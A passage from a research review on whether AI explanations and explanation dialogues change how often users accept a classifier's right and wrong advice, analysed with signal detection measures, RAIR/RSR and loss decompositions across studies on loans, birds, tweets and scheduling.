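With more than two classes, rejection is worth less, because someone who correctly rejects "Blanche" still has seven other styles to choose from. If q is the chance of then picking the right one, we have to multiply the right side by q, which is one seventh for a person who guesses. A beer novice therefore loses little accuracy by accepting everything, even from a mediocre classifier. This assumes that the novice can only guess after rejecting a decision. Often they could ask an expert or have the beer measured again, and they lose that chance when they accept a wrong decision.

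### Telling decisions apart and leaning towards acceptance

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, separates two things that acceptance rates mix together. It assumes that each decision gives the user some impression of how sound it is. Right decisions make a better impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The user accepts any decision whose impression exceeds a personal threshold. Two formulas recover the user's ability and the threshold from the observed rates:

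d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. The sensitivity d′ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average impressions of right and wrong decisions. The criterion c is the position of the threshold, and a negative value means the user leans towards accepting.

| | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
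| No explanation | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| Persuasive | 0.44 | −1.06 |
| Informative | 1.28 | −0.64 |

The persuasive explanations mostly moved the threshold, by about half a standard deviation. A change in threshold alone also changes H − F, so d′ is worth calculating. If users had kept their original d′ of 0.59 and only become readier to accept, F would have been about 0.76 when H was 0.90. H − F would then have fallen from 0.20 to 0.14, even though users were no worse at telling correct decisions from incorrect ones. F actually rose to 0.80, so users in this example did get somewhat worse at it.

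d′ is awkward to calculate when there are few wrong decisions. A user who sees ten and rejects them all has an F of zero, and z(0) is minus infinity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the usual correction, which adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of cases, so 0 out of 10 becomes 0.5 out of 11. That paper counts catching an error, rather than accepting a correct decision, as a hit, which leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c.

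*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that measures of accuracy and agreement can miss a shift in people's threshold for accepting a decision. People can also become more likely to reject recommendations. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), people who saw second opinions alongside an AI's recommendation accepted fewer wrong recommendations but also rejected more correct ones. If the study had included only wrong recommendations, the second opinions would have looked like an improvement.

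To test whether explanations improve discrimination between right and wrong decisions, a study must compare how much they change acceptance of each. Finding a significant rise for right decisions and a non-significant rise for wrong ones is not enough, because the two rises may be the same size. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compares the effects directly. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but their effect on following the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against reading the gain as better discrimination, though its results don't rule out a small difference.

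### The user's first answer

H and F still don't account for what users would have decided on their own. Suppose the loan officers in the invented example judge all 100 applications before seeing the classifier's decisions, and their answers match 50 of its 70 right decisions and 12 of its 30 wrong ones. If they then ignored the classifier, they would appear to accept 71 percent of its right decisions and 40 percent of its wrong ones. Their H − F would be 0.31, higher than the 0.20 for officers who considered its decisions without explanations, but it would come entirely from their own knowledge of loans.

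*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a two-stage design, in which people answer alone, see the classifier's advice, and then answer again. It measures reliance only where the first answer and the advice differ, which leaves four possible outcomes in a two-class task.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | the user rightly switched |
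| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | the user rightly stayed |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance |

Their two measures are

RAIR = rightly switched / (first answer wrong and advice right)

RSR = rightly stayed / (first answer right and advice wrong)

RAIR stands for relative AI reliance and RSR for relative self-reliance. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) adds the word "positive" to both names and uses the measures in an experiment with explanation dialogues about loans. It also reports two simpler measures, the agreement fraction (the share of all final answers that match the advice) and the switch fraction (the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the advice).

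In the loan example, the officers initially disagree with 20 correct decisions and 18 wrong ones. If no officer changes an answer that already matches the classifier's, the acceptance rates above give the following results.

| | Agreement fraction | Switch fraction | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 74 of 100 | 12 of 38 (32%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| Persuasive | 87 of 100 | 25 of 38 (66%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 6 of 18 (33%) |
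| Informative | 78 of 100 | 16 of 38 (42%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 15 of 18 (83%) |

Without explanations, officers switch to right advice 30 percent of the time and to wrong advice 33 percent of the time, so they are not selective. The persuasive explanations double both rates, so the officers remain just as unselective. H − F falls because the officers give up initial answers that contained some information.

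The two sets of explanations have the same RAIR and differ only in RSR, which can be measured only when some advice is wrong. Asking users for a first answer therefore would not reveal the difference in a study where the classifier is always right. It would show how many people changed their minds, but not whether they would have done so just as readily for a wrong decision. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a real case of this kind. Explanations that included examples gave a higher RAIR than explanations based on features alone, and a lower RSR than no explanation. The confidence intervals were wide, from about 0 to 33 percent for the gain and from 1 to 25 percent for the loss.

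RAIR and RSR also leave out cases where the user and the classifier make the same mistake, as happens with 12 of the 100 loan applications. Reading the classifier's reasons might make an officer notice that both were wrong. Schemmer and colleagues restrict their measures to disagreements and treat such a correction as collaboration rather than reliance. F reflects these corrections, which is a good reason to report it as well.

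### What answering first changes

The two-stage design is now standard in this research. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance, and 20 used it. But asking people to commit to an answer before they see the advice may change how they treat it.

*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises earlier findings that people who see the recommendation before answering tend to stay too close to it (anchoring). People who answer first accept fewer wrong recommendations, but may also ignore right ones. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) defends answering first on the grounds that people who see the advice together with the question have less reason to engage with the task, which can make over-reliance look higher than it is.

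*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions and suggests that people hold firmly to their own opinions. It estimates that people who disagreed with correct AI advice adopted it only 34 percent of the time. When the researchers instead used a second person's independent answer to settle these disagreements, that answer matched the AI's 71 percent of the time. Stubbornness may not explain the whole gap, because the people who disagreed had already shown that they saw the case differently, and the second person had not. People's attachment to their first answers also protected them from bad advice. They kept a right answer against wrong advice 80 percent of the time, whereas the second person sided with the right answer only 47 percent of the time.

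Researchers can have a separate group judge the same cases without advice instead of asking each participant for a first answer. Berger and colleagues do this for the datasets in which different people worked with and without the AI. If 40 percent of the unadvised group disagree with the classifier on a case, but only 25 percent of the advised group do, the advice has removed 15 of a possible 40 percentage points of disagreement, a switching rate of 37.5 percent. This rate is a group average, so it cannot show which individuals changed their minds.

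### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

RAIR and RSR classify each choice by how it turned out. This can be unfair to users, who may have had good reason to follow advice that happened to be wrong. It can also produce puzzling diagnoses. If people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on the AI too little, yet most of their losses may come from accepting wrong advice, which counts as relying on it too much.

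Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, resolve this by comparing people with an ideally rational decision-maker. They define the reliance level as the probability of following the AI when it disagrees with the person's own answer, which is the switch fraction. They then compare four scores:

- The baseline is the score from always following the AI or always following the human, whichever is better.
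- The benchmark is the score of a rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and picks the answer more likely to be right.
- The constrained benchmark is the best score anyone could get while switching exactly as often as the real users do.
- The fourth score is the one that users actually achieve.

The reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark, and it comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The discrimination loss is the gap between the constrained benchmark and the users' actual score, and it comes from following the AI on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, so a loss of 1 equals everything a rational person could gain by combining the two sources.

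In the loan example, the baseline is 70 percent, from always accepting the classifier's decision. Under the simplifying assumption that a rational officer settles every disagreement correctly, the benchmark is 88 percent, since both the officer and the classifier are wrong in the remaining 12 cases. Officers without explanations switch 12 times. They would score 80 percent if every switch were to correct advice, but they score 68. With the persuasive explanations, they switch 25 times and could score 83 percent, but they score 69.

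| | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss | Reliance loss, scaled | Discrimination loss, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 8 points | 12 points | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Persuasive | 5 points | 14 points | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Informative | 4 points | 6 points | 0.22 | 0.33 |

By this measure, the persuasive explanations brought officers closer to the right amount of reliance on the AI but made them worse at choosing when to rely on it. Losses are measured in points of accuracy because relying too much or too little does not always reduce accuracy. If the person and the AI are equally uninformative, accuracy is the same however often the person switches.

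The benchmark is hard to estimate because real cases rarely contain enough information to settle every disagreement, and when the cases are long texts, almost every one is unique. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper bound by treating each observed outcome as if it had been predictable, and a lower bound by grouping similar cases together.

They applied the framework to data from Bansal and colleagues, who had people answer law-school admission test questions with an AI's help. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this barely lowered their performance. Nearly all of the shortfall came from misjudging which questions to follow it on, so telling them to trust the AI less would hardly have helped.

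Guo and colleagues reanalyzed a study by Fogliato and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Participants who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw the prediction first. Answering first may therefore change how often people follow the AI's advice without making them better at choosing when to follow it.

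### In defence of acceptance

There is still a good case for wanting users to accept more of a classifier's decisions. Some of its errors follow a pattern that a person could learn to recognise, but others look just like correct decisions. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if nobody can detect the errors, the best policy is always to follow either the user or the classifier, whichever is more accurate on average. In that case, if the classifier is much better than its users, explanations that merely persuade them will lead to better decisions.

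This situation occurs in one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues examined, in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews. People were right 51 percent of the time on their own, and the AI 87 percent. Berger and colleagues calculate that these people would have done as well as or better than the method with a second person simply by taking more advice, without judging any better when to take it. The researchers also find that people generally take too little advice, so a push towards acceptance is often an improvement.

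The defence depends on knowing that the classifier is more accurate than the user, which we can't learn from acceptance rates. Persuasion also has a limit, because a user who accepts every decision is only as accurate as the classifier. In the loan example, the classifier is 70 percent accurate, while the informative explanations raise officers' accuracy to 78 percent. If accepting every decision is the best policy, telling users how accurate the classifier is, or letting it decide, would be simpler than a dialogue.

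Experiments with many wrong decisions can mislead in the opposite direction. Schemmer and colleagues used a classifier with 86 percent accuracy but chose 16 reviews so that it was wrong on half of them, which gave them enough errors to measure RSR. If the persuasive explanations in the invented example were tested on such a balanced set, users' accuracy would fall from 60 to 55 percent. With the same H and F but a classifier that is right 86 percent of the time, it would rise from 74 to 80 percent. Researchers can estimate users' accuracy at the classifier's real error rate by putting the measured H and F into the accuracy formula with the real p. This works only if users would accept decisions at the same rates when errors are rare, and people who have just seen the classifier fail several times may be warier.

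## Do explanations change acceptance when users cannot ask questions?

Experiments with one-shot explanations, which users cannot question, provide a baseline for judging dialogues. If a few highlighted words already make people accept more decisions, both right and wrong, and a dialogue has the same effect, then the questions added nothing. Most of these experiments, unlike the beer study, include wrong decisions.

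### Auditors and expert systems

Before classifiers that learn from data became common, researchers studied expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the field, reports that physicians whom Teach and Shortliffe surveyed in 1981 wanted these systems to explain their advice, preferably in a natural-language dialogue.

In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) showed twenty practising auditors a simulated expert system's conclusions about a hypothetical medical products company. The auditors rated their belief in six conclusions before and after seeing an explanation. There were three types of explanation. A "trace" listed the steps that led to the conclusion, a "justification" gave the causal argument behind each step, and a "strategy" described the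 system's overall plan. The explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the conclusions, and justifications had the largest effect.

The beer dialogue offers only something like a trace. It can list the conditions on the tree's path, but it cannot explain why a pale, mild beer should count as a Blanche, because the tree learned those conditions from data. The beer system therefore cannot give the kind of explanation that influenced the auditors most.

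The auditors had already seen each conclusion when they gave their first rating, so the change in rating separates the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. But the auditors were all in one group, so some of the change might have come from simply thinking about the conclusion again. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also tries to separate the effects of advice and explanation, by revealing the prediction and the explanation in stages.

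Ye and Johnson also measured only belief and did not report separate results for right and wrong conclusions. They describe auditing as a field where it is hard to verify whether a decision is correct. The auditors may have had good reason to believe the conclusions more strongly, or the explanations may have persuaded them without good reason.

Later work with a fully functioning system found a similar effect on behaviour. In *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations*, 146 insolvency professionals were more likely to follow the system's recommendations when explanations were available. Swinney had already studied 41 auditors in 1995, out of concern that a favourable conclusion from an expert system would make them less sceptical, when scepticism is a large part of an audit's purpose.

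### Following right and wrong advice

The best-known result with learned classifiers comes from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021). Participants answered law-school questions, or judged whether reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct.

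Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found a similar pattern when a language model wrote the explanations. They showed 320 people 20 cases each and asked either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o made the predictions, with an accuracy of about 67 to 76 percent. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also read a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Everyone learned after each case whether their answer was correct.

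Only the neutral explanations raised reliance significantly, although the researchers had predicted that more persuasive wording would raise reliance and lower accuracy. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups. In an exploratory analysis, acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as acceptance of right ones, which may explain why the extra reliance did not improve accuracy.

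As with the persuasive explanations in the loan example, such a shift barely changes accuracy. If the AI is right 70 percent of the time, accepting both right and wrong predictions five percentage points more often raises accuracy by only two points. The experiment had 80 people per type of explanation, each giving 20 answers, so chance could produce a difference of that size. The result is evidence against a large benefit, but a small gain or a small loss is still possible.

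The effect may also depend on what the system recommends. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes an experiment in which evaluators screened innovation ideas with an AI's help. Narrative explanations made them disproportionately likely to follow the AI's recommendations to reject ideas, including ideas that an expert panel thought should have gone forward. Averaging over all recommendations could hide this effect.

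Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, used a two-stage design to see who switched answers. Their analysis covers 283 people who predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. The participants then saw the predictions of an AI that was right about 11 of the 15, and answered again. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched 48 percent of the time if it was right and 34 percent if it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 65.5 to 72.3 percent, about what they would have scored by always following the AI.

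Some participants got no explanation. The others saw how much each feature counted towards the prediction, shown as coloured highlights in the data table, a bar chart or text. Highlights had no significant effect on switching, but bar charts multiplied the odds of switching by 4.9 and text by 6.5. The paper describes people who saw text as 6.5 times as likely to switch, which overstates the effect. If 30 percent of people would switch without an explanation, multiplying the odds by 6.5 raises that to about 74 percent. The estimate for text is also very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2.0 to 21.7.

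The figure for text applies to people without experience of AI. For those who had some, the model's estimate shrinks to a factor of about 1.8. The switching rates suggest that the inexperienced were persuaded without becoming more selective:

| Explanation and user | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Text, no experience of AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text, experience of AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |
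| Bar chart, experience of AI | 53.0% | 59.0% |

The differences between these subgroups are weak evidence because the AI was wrong about only four students and the researchers looked for patterns after their original plan had failed. The comparison with no explanation is also flawed because the system changed along with the explanation. Participants who saw no explanation or only highlights took part in a first round, for which the researchers had scripted the AI's advice, while those who saw bar charts or texts took part in a second round with a real model of the same accuracy.

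### Explanations that make users reject more

Explanations can also make people less willing to accept a decision. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022), 709 people judged whether an image classifier's label was right. Each person saw 30 images, either of birds or of a broad mix of objects and animals. The researchers sampled the images so that each classifier was wrong on half of them.

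Everyone saw the classifier's label and confidence, along with a few sample images of the class. One group got no explanation. Another saw up to five training images that the classifier had found most similar to the one being classified. Two more groups saw similar images with boxes around the patches that the classifier had matched, such as two birds' heads. Their classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, match patches in different ways.

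The table gives the results for birds. Some of the acceptance rates are calculated from the groups' overall accuracy and the equal numbers of right and wrong labels. The values in the last column come from applying the accuracy formula from the loan example to each classifier's normal accuracy on birds (83 to 86 percent).

| Explanation | Accepted right labels | Accepted wrong labels | Difference (H − F) | d′ | Accuracy in the experiment | Accuracy at the normal error rate |
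|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 58.8% | 31 points | 1.05 | 65.5% | 83.0% |
| Similar images | 96.3% | 66.8% | 30 points | 1.35 | 64.8% | 87.1% |
| With patches, EMD-Corr | 84.9% | 49.7% | 35 points | 1.04 | 67.6% | 79.7% |
| With patches, CHM-Corr | 86.0% | 46.6% | 39 points | 1.17 | 69.7% | 80.5% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that similar images without boxes tend to lead users to trust wrong labels, while matched patches help users reject them. But users who saw similar images also accepted more correct labels, and they had the highest d′ of the four groups, a measure of how well they told correct labels from wrong ones. Acceptance was so close to 100 percent that d′ is too unstable to establish which group was best at this, but it does suggest that much of the difference between the groups was in how willing people were to accept any label.

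At the normal error rate, the ranking would reverse if people still accepted correct and wrong labels at the same rates when errors are rarer. Users who saw similar images without boxes would then be the most accurate, and the only group more accurate than the classifier they used. The boxes helped users catch more errors but also led them to reject more correct labels, which are far more common in practice. The boxes could still be useful where a wrong label does much more harm than an unnecessary check.

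The four groups also judged different classifiers, which make different mistakes, so part of the difference may come from the images. A fairer test keeps the classifier and the images the same and hides only the boxes. For birds, this test showed that the content of the explanation helped people judge. With CHM-Corr, users were right 69.7 percent of the time when they could see the boxes and 65.7 percent when they could not. With EMD-Corr, they were right 67.6 and 64.1 percent of the time.

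The boxes made no significant difference with the more familiar images. The group without any explanation did best at 81.6 percent, compared with 75.8 to 78.9 percent for the others. Most people can already tell a toaster from a hen, so perhaps explanations help only when they supply something the user doesn't know, such as how two species of flycatcher differ.

### Reasons without information

An explanation might also increase acceptance simply because it is there. In 1978 Ellen Langer and colleagues found that people about to use a photocopier were more likely to let someone else go first if that person gave a reason, even an empty one such as needing to make copies. When the request was bigger, an empty reason no longer helped but a real one did. Empty reasons like this are called placebic, after the placebo in medicine.

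Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, studied classifiers that detect offensive tweets. Participants labelled 15 tweets, then labelled them again while seeing a classifier's predictions. The study collected 286 valid responses across nine conditions, which combined three levels of accuracy with three types of explanation. The classifiers were right 97, 76 or 3 percent of the time, and the researchers had trained the least accurate one on reversed labels. Participants saw either no explanation, the four words that most influenced the classifier's prediction, or four words picked at random.

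Participants' first labels show how often they moved to the classifier's answer when they had disagreed with it:

| Classifier accuracy | Highlighted words | Moved to a right prediction | Moved to a wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | none | 26% | 6% |
| 97% | faithful | 32% | 36% |
| 97% | random | 19% | 17% |
| 76% | none | 33% | 11% |
| 76% | faithful | 27% | 12% |
| 76% | random | 19% | 13% |
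| 3% | none | 33% | 9% |
| 3% | faithful | 17% | 7% |
| 3% | random | 25% | 7% |

With the most accurate classifier, faithful explanations made people six times as likely to follow it when it was wrong, but barely changed how often they accepted a useful correction. The explanations misled people even though they correctly identified the words behind the classifier's mistakes.

But the 36 percent figure rests on very little data. Each participant saw at most one wrong prediction from this classifier, and each condition had about 32 people, so at most about eleven people followed the error. With the 76 percent classifier, which made three or four mistakes per participant, faithful explanations barely changed how often participants followed wrong predictions.

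The content of an explanation matters at least somewhat. With both of the better classifiers, people switched to correct predictions less often when they saw random words highlighted than when they saw faithful highlights or none. With the 76 percent classifier, random highlights also lowered reported trust from 2.6 to 2.2 on a five-point scale, while faithful ones left it unchanged. Participants evidently noticed that the random highlights made no sense and trusted the classifier less as a result.

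This differs from Langer's study because a random word such as "the" looks wrong as a reason, while needing to make copies at least sounds like one. The highlights also carried some information. Given only the four random words, the most accurate classifier still reached its original label 74 percent of the time, compared with about half for guessing.

Random highlights are also both unfaithful and implausible, so the experiment cannot show which of the two put people off. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) define a meaningful explanation as one that fits human logic. A faithful explanation may not do so if the classifier relies on odd features. To test whether users can detect unfaithfulness itself, researchers would have to show them plausible explanations that misdescribe the classifier. Papenmeier and colleagues identify this as a question for future work.

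People's reported trust in the 97 percent classifier did not match their behavior. Reported trust was 3.0 without explanations and 2.7 with either kind of highlighting, yet people who saw no explanation were the least likely to agree with the classifier when it was wrong. A researcher who relied on the questionnaire alone would have concluded that explanations made people more cautious.

Hardly any users accepted the 3 percent classifier's decisions, with or without explanations. This is only partly reassuring, because users need only a few tweets to notice that a system labels nearly every insult harmless.

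Spillner and colleagues' second round also provided unplanned evidence on whether an explanation's content matters. They hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the answer that contradicted both the data and the AI. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87 percent missed it. Participants also spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in 44.8 percent of cases. Those who answered quickly were about as accurate as those who took longer, so this doesn't mean they weren't trying.

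The hidden instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, so participants had little reason to read on. They generally spent about half as long on their second answer when the AI agreed with them. If users don't read an explanation, it can't help them notice a mistake they share with the AI.

### Explanations that users like but do not act on

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations with sixteen hospital staff, twelve of them ward managers or assistant managers who plan shifts. A program suggested changes to a shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off when it predicted overstaffing. The suggestions came from a rule-based procedure rather than a classifier, but participants still had to accept or decline each one. Each participant judged six suggestions with short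 explanations and six without.

Participants accepted an average of 4.50 of the six suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without. Their confidence in their decisions was 5.75 with explanations and 5.69 without, on a seven-point scale. Neither difference was close to significant, although participants liked the explanations. Of their 49 comments about them, 32 were positive and only four were negative, and five people said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice.

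The study had 16 participants, who varied a good deal in how many suggestions they accepted, so it could easily have missed a modest effect, such as an average change of half a suggestion. Three participants did not notice the explanations. The explanations also contained little information. One read "reduction of overstaffing, reduction of understaffing", which an experienced planner might already assume to be the purpose of any such change.

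Eye-tracking glasses showed that, with explanations, the typical share of viewing time participants spent on the shift plan fell from 71 to 64 percent, while the share spent on the advice rose from 19 to 24 percent. Rollwagen and colleagues infer that the explanations replaced some of the participants' own checking, and they compare this to the placebic effect. If so, an explanation can make people decide less carefully even when it doesn't change how often they accept the advice.

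That reading goes further than the data. Any added text reduces the share of viewing time left for everything else on the screen, and the drop in actual time spent on the plan, from an average of 124 seconds to 104, was not reliable. The researchers also did not score the suggestions as right or wrong. To find out whether people checked less well, they would have to plant bad suggestions and count how many of them people accepted with and without explanations.

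Martens and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Marusich and colleagues, found a similar gap between approval and behaviour. General users found stories written by a language model more convincing than the technical explanations they were based on in at least 90 percent of cases, but the stories did not change how often users' decisions agreed with the AI's.

### Pooled results

A meta-analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found that people who had an AI's predictions and explanations performed better than people working alone. But it found no effect on performance from adding explanations to the predictions. Marusich and colleagues consider their own results consistent with this meta-analysis.

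Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and compared people working with an AI against whichever of the two did better alone. On average the combination did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Whether the AI's advice came with an explanation made no significant difference. This last finding comes from comparing separate experiments, which also differed in their tasks and systems, so it is weaker evidence than experiments that test the same advice with and without an explanation.

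Both meta-analyses measure accuracy, so they cannot show that explanations leave acceptance unchanged. An average can also hide benefits, such as those of the matched patches for birds. Marusich and colleagues point to another exception, a 2024 experiment by Leichtmann and colleagues at a public art festival, in which explanations improved people's decisions about picking mushrooms.

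## Does a dialogue help users tell right advice from wrong?

One-shot explanations often lead people to accept more of a classifier's decisions without making them better at telling right decisions from wrong ones. A dialogue might help, because users can ask about whatever makes them doubt a decision. To test this, He and colleagues had 306 people judge loan applications with advice from a classifier that was sometimes wrong.

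Every participant judged the same ten applicants, in random order. They saw eleven features of each applicant, including income, loan amount and credit history, and decided whether the applicant was creditworthy. Then they saw the classifier's advice and gave a final answer. By design, the advice was right for seven applicants and wrong for three. In a pilot, 20 people without advice got about 60 percent of the cases right, so people could expect to do better by always following the classifier.

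There were five groups:

- The no-explanation group saw only the advice.
- The dashboard group could open five kinds of explanation from a row of tabs.
- The scripted-dialogue group got the same five kinds by choosing questions in a chat.
- The criteria-dialogue group used a similar chat, which also took up the three features that the user had named as most important to their own first answer.
- The agent-dialogue group could type any question to an agent built on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model released in 2023. The agent chose among the five kinds of explanation and put the results into words.

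Since the dashboard and the dialogues drew on the same explanations, comparing them shows whether the conversation itself made a difference.

### What users could ask

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How does a feature affect creditworthiness in general? | a chart of how the predicted probability changes as that feature varies |
| Which features mattered most to this prediction? | a chart of how strongly each feature supports or opposes it |
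| What is the smallest change that would reverse the prediction? | a counterfactual explanation in words |
| What would the classifier predict for a different profile? | a new prediction, after the user edits the applicant's details |
| Which steps led to this prediction? | a path through a decision tree |

Editing the profile lets users test the classifier in a way the beer dialogue did not. For example, they could raise a rejected applicant's income and check the new prediction. If the classifier then rated the applicant as less creditworthy, users would have a reason to doubt its advice.

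The answer to the last question may not have been faithful to the classifier. The classifier was built with XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, so no single path determines its prediction. For this explanation, the paper refers to a standard program that builds one tree, which suggests that the path in the answer came from a simpler stand-in model.

None of the five questions is about how often the classifier is wrong. Users of the agent could have asked about this themselves. The 61 people in that group sent 1,946 messages, or about three per applicant. Around 40 percent came from the five questions, which the agent offered as hints. Other messages were greetings or requests for the agent's opinion, such as whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy. Users most needed an answer about creditworthiness, but the agent was poorly equipped to give an independent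 one because all its tools explain the classifier's prediction.

People in the two scripted dialogues mostly asked how a feature works in general, about 14 times each over the ten cases. People in the agent group asked this fewer than four times and asked more about the specific applicant. He et al. suspect that the fixed order of the scripted menu steered people's questions, since the agent showed its hints in random order.

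Participants with explanations also had to view at least two per applicant before moving on. *Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility* (Aishwarya, 2023), a master's thesis that reports the same experiment without the agent group, describes this rule for both the dashboard and the scripted dialogues. The results therefore describe people who had to ask for explanations, whereas participants in the beer study could accept or reject a decision without asking anything.

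### What the groups decided

RAIR is how often users switched to the right advice after a wrong first answer, and RSR is how often they kept a right first answer when the advice was wrong.

| Group | Agreement fraction | Switch fraction | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 74% | 31% | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 86% | 57% | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 min |
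| Scripted dialogue | 89% | 58% | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 min |
| Criteria dialogue | 85% | 57% | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 min |
| Agent dialogue | 89% | 57% | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 min |

The four groups that saw explanations agreed with the advice and switched to it significantly more often than the no-explanation group. They also had a significantly lower RSR, meaning they more often gave up a right answer when the advice was wrong. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.059), and every group scored below the 70 percent it would have got by always following the classifier.

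Only the scripted dialogue had a significantly higher RAIR than no explanation, and this result is shaky. The researchers tested four hypotheses, so they lowered their significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125. The overall test for RAIR gave p = 0.026, which is above the stricter threshold. Aishwarya's test on the four original groups had just met it, at p = 0.012.

Most of the change came with having explanations in any form. The switch fraction was 31 percent without explanations, 57 percent with a dashboard, and 57 or 58 percent in the three dialogues. The scripted dialogue did not differ significantly from the dashboard on any of these measures, although fairly large differences remain possible. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives 95 percent confidence intervals for the scripted dialogue's advantage over the dashboard of −6 to +26 percentage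 points for RAIR and −21 to +9 for RSR.

Even the increase from no explanation to a dashboard may not be due entirely to the content of the explanations. People with explanations spent much longer on the task, and some may have followed the advice because they had spent so long looking at it or wanted to finish. They earned a flat £4 plus five pence for each correct final answer, so they had little financial reason to question the classifier's advice. A comparison group that had to open two uninformative screens per applicant would help separate these effects from the effect of the content.

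The criteria dialogue was meant to make users more critical. For example, after a chart of important features, it showed users how the three features they had named fared in that chart. The idea comes from "evaluative AI", computer scientist Tim Miller's proposal for systems that offer evidence for and against people's own hypotheses. The study by He and colleagues found no significant difference in trust or appropriate reliance between this dialogue and the plain scripted one. But users of the criteria dialogue still saw the classifier's advice, whereas in Miller's approach, as Aishwarya describes it, the system presents evidence without recommending an answer. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well the full proposal would work.

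### Accepting right advice and wrong advice

RAIR and RSR are hard to interpret here because the advice was wrong in only three cases. If a participant's first answers agreed with all three wrong decisions, they had no correct first answer to keep, so the formula for RSR divides by zero. This would happen to one person in eight if first answers in those cases were like coin tosses. Neither the paper nor the thesis explains how the researchers scored such people. If they gave them a zero, a group that agreed with the classifier from the start would get a lower RSR even if its members didn't change right answers to wrong ones more often. Readers can check the scoring in the public responses and code, in He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), *User Interaction Dataset associated with IUI 2025 paper*.

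The agreement fraction and accuracy avoid this problem, because every participant has a value for both. With seven right decisions and three wrong ones, the earlier formulas for acceptance and accuracy can be solved for F and H, the shares of wrong and right advice that users accept:

F = (agreement − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6

H = (agreement + accuracy − 0.3) / 1.4

| Group | Accepted right advice (H) | Accepted wrong advice (F) | Difference (H − F) |
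|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 76% | 70% | 6 points |
| Dashboard | 86% | 85% | 1 point |
| Scripted dialogue | 90% | 87% | 3 points |
| Criteria dialogue | 85% | 85% | 0 points |
| Agent dialogue | 87% | 93% | −6 points |

The published averages are rounded, so each difference could be off by almost two points. Gaps of a few points between groups could also easily be due to chance.

No group was good at telling right advice from wrong. Even without explanations, people accepted wrong advice nearly as often as right advice, and explanations raised both rates. In signal detection theory terms, the threshold for accepting advice (c) was about −0.6 without explanations and between −1.0 and −1.3 with them. Sensitivity (d′) was close to zero in most groups and negative with the agent.

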